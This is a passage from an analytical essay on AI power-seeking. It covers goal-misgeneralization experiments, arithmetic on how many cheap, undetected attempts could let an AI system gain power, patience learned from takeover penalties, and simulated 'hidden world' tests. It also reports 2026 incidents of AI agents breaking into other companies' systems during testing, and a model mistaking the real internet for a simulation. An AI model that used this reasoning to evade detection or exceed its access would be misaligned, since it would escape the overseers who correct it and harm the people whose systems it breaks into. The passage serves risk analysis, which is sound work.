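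A raw success rate can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because many coins lay in its path. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind the agent.

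Those 100,000 levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. By a rough calculation, this is a weak signal. In 1,000 levels, 20 would have a moved coin. If an agent that always runs right picks up 55% of those by accident and gets every other coin, it misses 9 coins, or 0.9% of its reward.

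*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's proprietary method, which proposed two possible goals. A person chose the right one, and the agent trained further on the new levels using that goal. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, so the repair was only partial.

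These repairs worked because the researchers knew which two things to separate. Domain randomization has a similar limitation. Varying friction makes a robot's skill more robust, but it makes the robot's goal more robust only if it also separates the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. Suppose honesty is always the most profitable policy in a simulated shop. An agent that values honesty and one that values only money will behave the same way there, however much the designers vary the weather and the suppliers, but they will behave differently in a real shop where cheating is more profitable.

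### From a wrong goal to a harmful one

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to power-seeking because it involves resources. The agent moved through a maze, collecting keys and using each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had come to treat keys as something like a goal in themselves, rather than only a means of opening chests.

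Ngo suggests that this could happen on a larger scale. An agent that was always rewarded for accumulating resources in training might adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible, and agents that trained against each other might keep trying to outcompete everyone in the real world. He says that describing how goals generalise is difficult and speculative. The key-collecting agent modestly supports the first suggestion, but its maze contained no people, so it could not get keys at anyone's expense.

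In some games, the danger would come from a goal that transfers correctly. An agent that pursued the aim of Diplomacy in real politics would seek conquest, even though its goal had not misgeneralized. With war games, developers should want the skill to transfer without the goal.

Competition may also affect whether an agent has far-reaching goals. Ngo divides agency into several abilities, including awareness of oneself as part of the world, long-range planning and sensitivity to distant effects. He argues that these abilities develop only if training selects for them. A complex simulated world would do this, because agents that think further ahead tend to do better there. He thinks competition among agents might strengthen this pressure, since rivals force each other to adapt their plans. But he adds that the overall effect is very hard to predict, and that interaction among humans also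 produced altruism.

The self-play experiments support a weaker version of the argument about power-seeking AI. The soccer-playing humanoid learned through competition to shield the ball from a rival, but such responses lasted seconds, and its training never required long-term planning.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during testing, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments. It also reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that examined OpenAI's case, described the agents as seeking a high score rather than following a longer-term scheme. These cases are therefore good evidence that habits from training can do real harm, but weak evidence that the agents sought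 power for later use.

### Cheap errors and many attempts

If strategic skill transfers badly, the danger from power-seeking AI may be limited. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent whose abilities fail in a new setting poses only the risk of accidents due to incompetence. Experiments with real businesses give this objection a lot of support. In one, reporters persuaded an agent to give up its entire stock, and an agent so easily manipulated is unlikely to outmanoeuvre a government.

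However, partial transfer may be enough where errors are cheap and attempts are many. If each attempt has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of its AI model, Alex, so 300 attempts would not take long.

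This formula assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a chance c of alerting people, who then stop all further attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends the whole effort with probability (1 − p)c, or leaves everything as it was. If attempts can otherwise continue without limit, only the first two outcomes matter, and the chance of eventual success is

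p / [p + (1 − p)c]

With p still at 1%, the result depends heavily on c:

| Chance that a failure ends all attempts | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

The reply is therefore strong for actions like sending a misleading email, which the recipient may delete, and weak for an open attempt to seize a company. Gaining a lot of power would also usually require many steps to succeed in a row. A plan with ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 35% of the time.

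Copies of one model may not provide independent attempts either. They share blind spots, so a plan that fails because of a blind spot is likely to fail for every copy. People can also try many attacks on an AI system, each using few resources, as the Go researchers did against KataGo.

Persuasion is probably the best current example of a task where mistakes have little consequence for an AI system. The system loses almost nothing when a conversation fails, and even an effect of 1.9 points could decide a close vote if it reached enough voters, though reaching them is hard. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid, and that the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which few people would spend on a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

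Stopping failed attempts may not be enough in the long run. Cotra argues that if developers heavily penalize a model for attempting a takeover, training is likely to make it more patient. It would then fail less often in ways that people notice, which would lower c.

### Testing AI systems in a world that hides the real one

If developers can't infer an agent's goals from its training score, they could try to infer them from its behaviour in a setting where it can do no harm. In 2022 the researcher Jacob Cannell proposed testing AI systems in simulated worlds that hide the real one. The agents might live in a society without computers, for example, and know only what that society knows. They wouldn't know they were being tested, so they would have no reason to fake good behaviour. Developers could watch what the agents did with power over one another and use only the designs whose agents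 behaved well.

This directly addresses Alex's deception, which depends on knowing about the judges. But good behaviour in the hidden world may not predict behaviour outside it, for the same reason that the CoinRun agent's perfect-looking play did not predict how it would behave elsewhere. If kindness to neighbours is always rewarded in the simulated village, the test can't distinguish an agent that cares about its neighbours from one that cares about being repaid.

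The test also requires an agent that is ignorant of our world, but most jobs require knowledge of it. An agent from a world without computers can't run a software company until it has learned about ours, and that learning might change its behaviour. Developers could instead train a new agent of the same design on real-world text, but then only the training method would have passed the test. Cotra doubts that censorship would work in any case. She argues that a very intelligent system could infer its situation from less obvious clues, and that removing them all would destroy much of the system's economic value.

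An agent can also mistake the real world for a simulation. According to Fortune, Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model continued to believe it was in a simulated environment even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Long experience of simulated worlds might make this mistake more common.

A hidden world could still help reject bad designs. Suppose 50 of 100 designs are harmful, and testing them in the hidden world exposes 30 of those and passes all the safe ones. Of the 70 that pass, 20 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 50% to 29%. But if the harmful designs misbehave only when they can gain power over real people, the test exposes none of them and the share stays at 50%.
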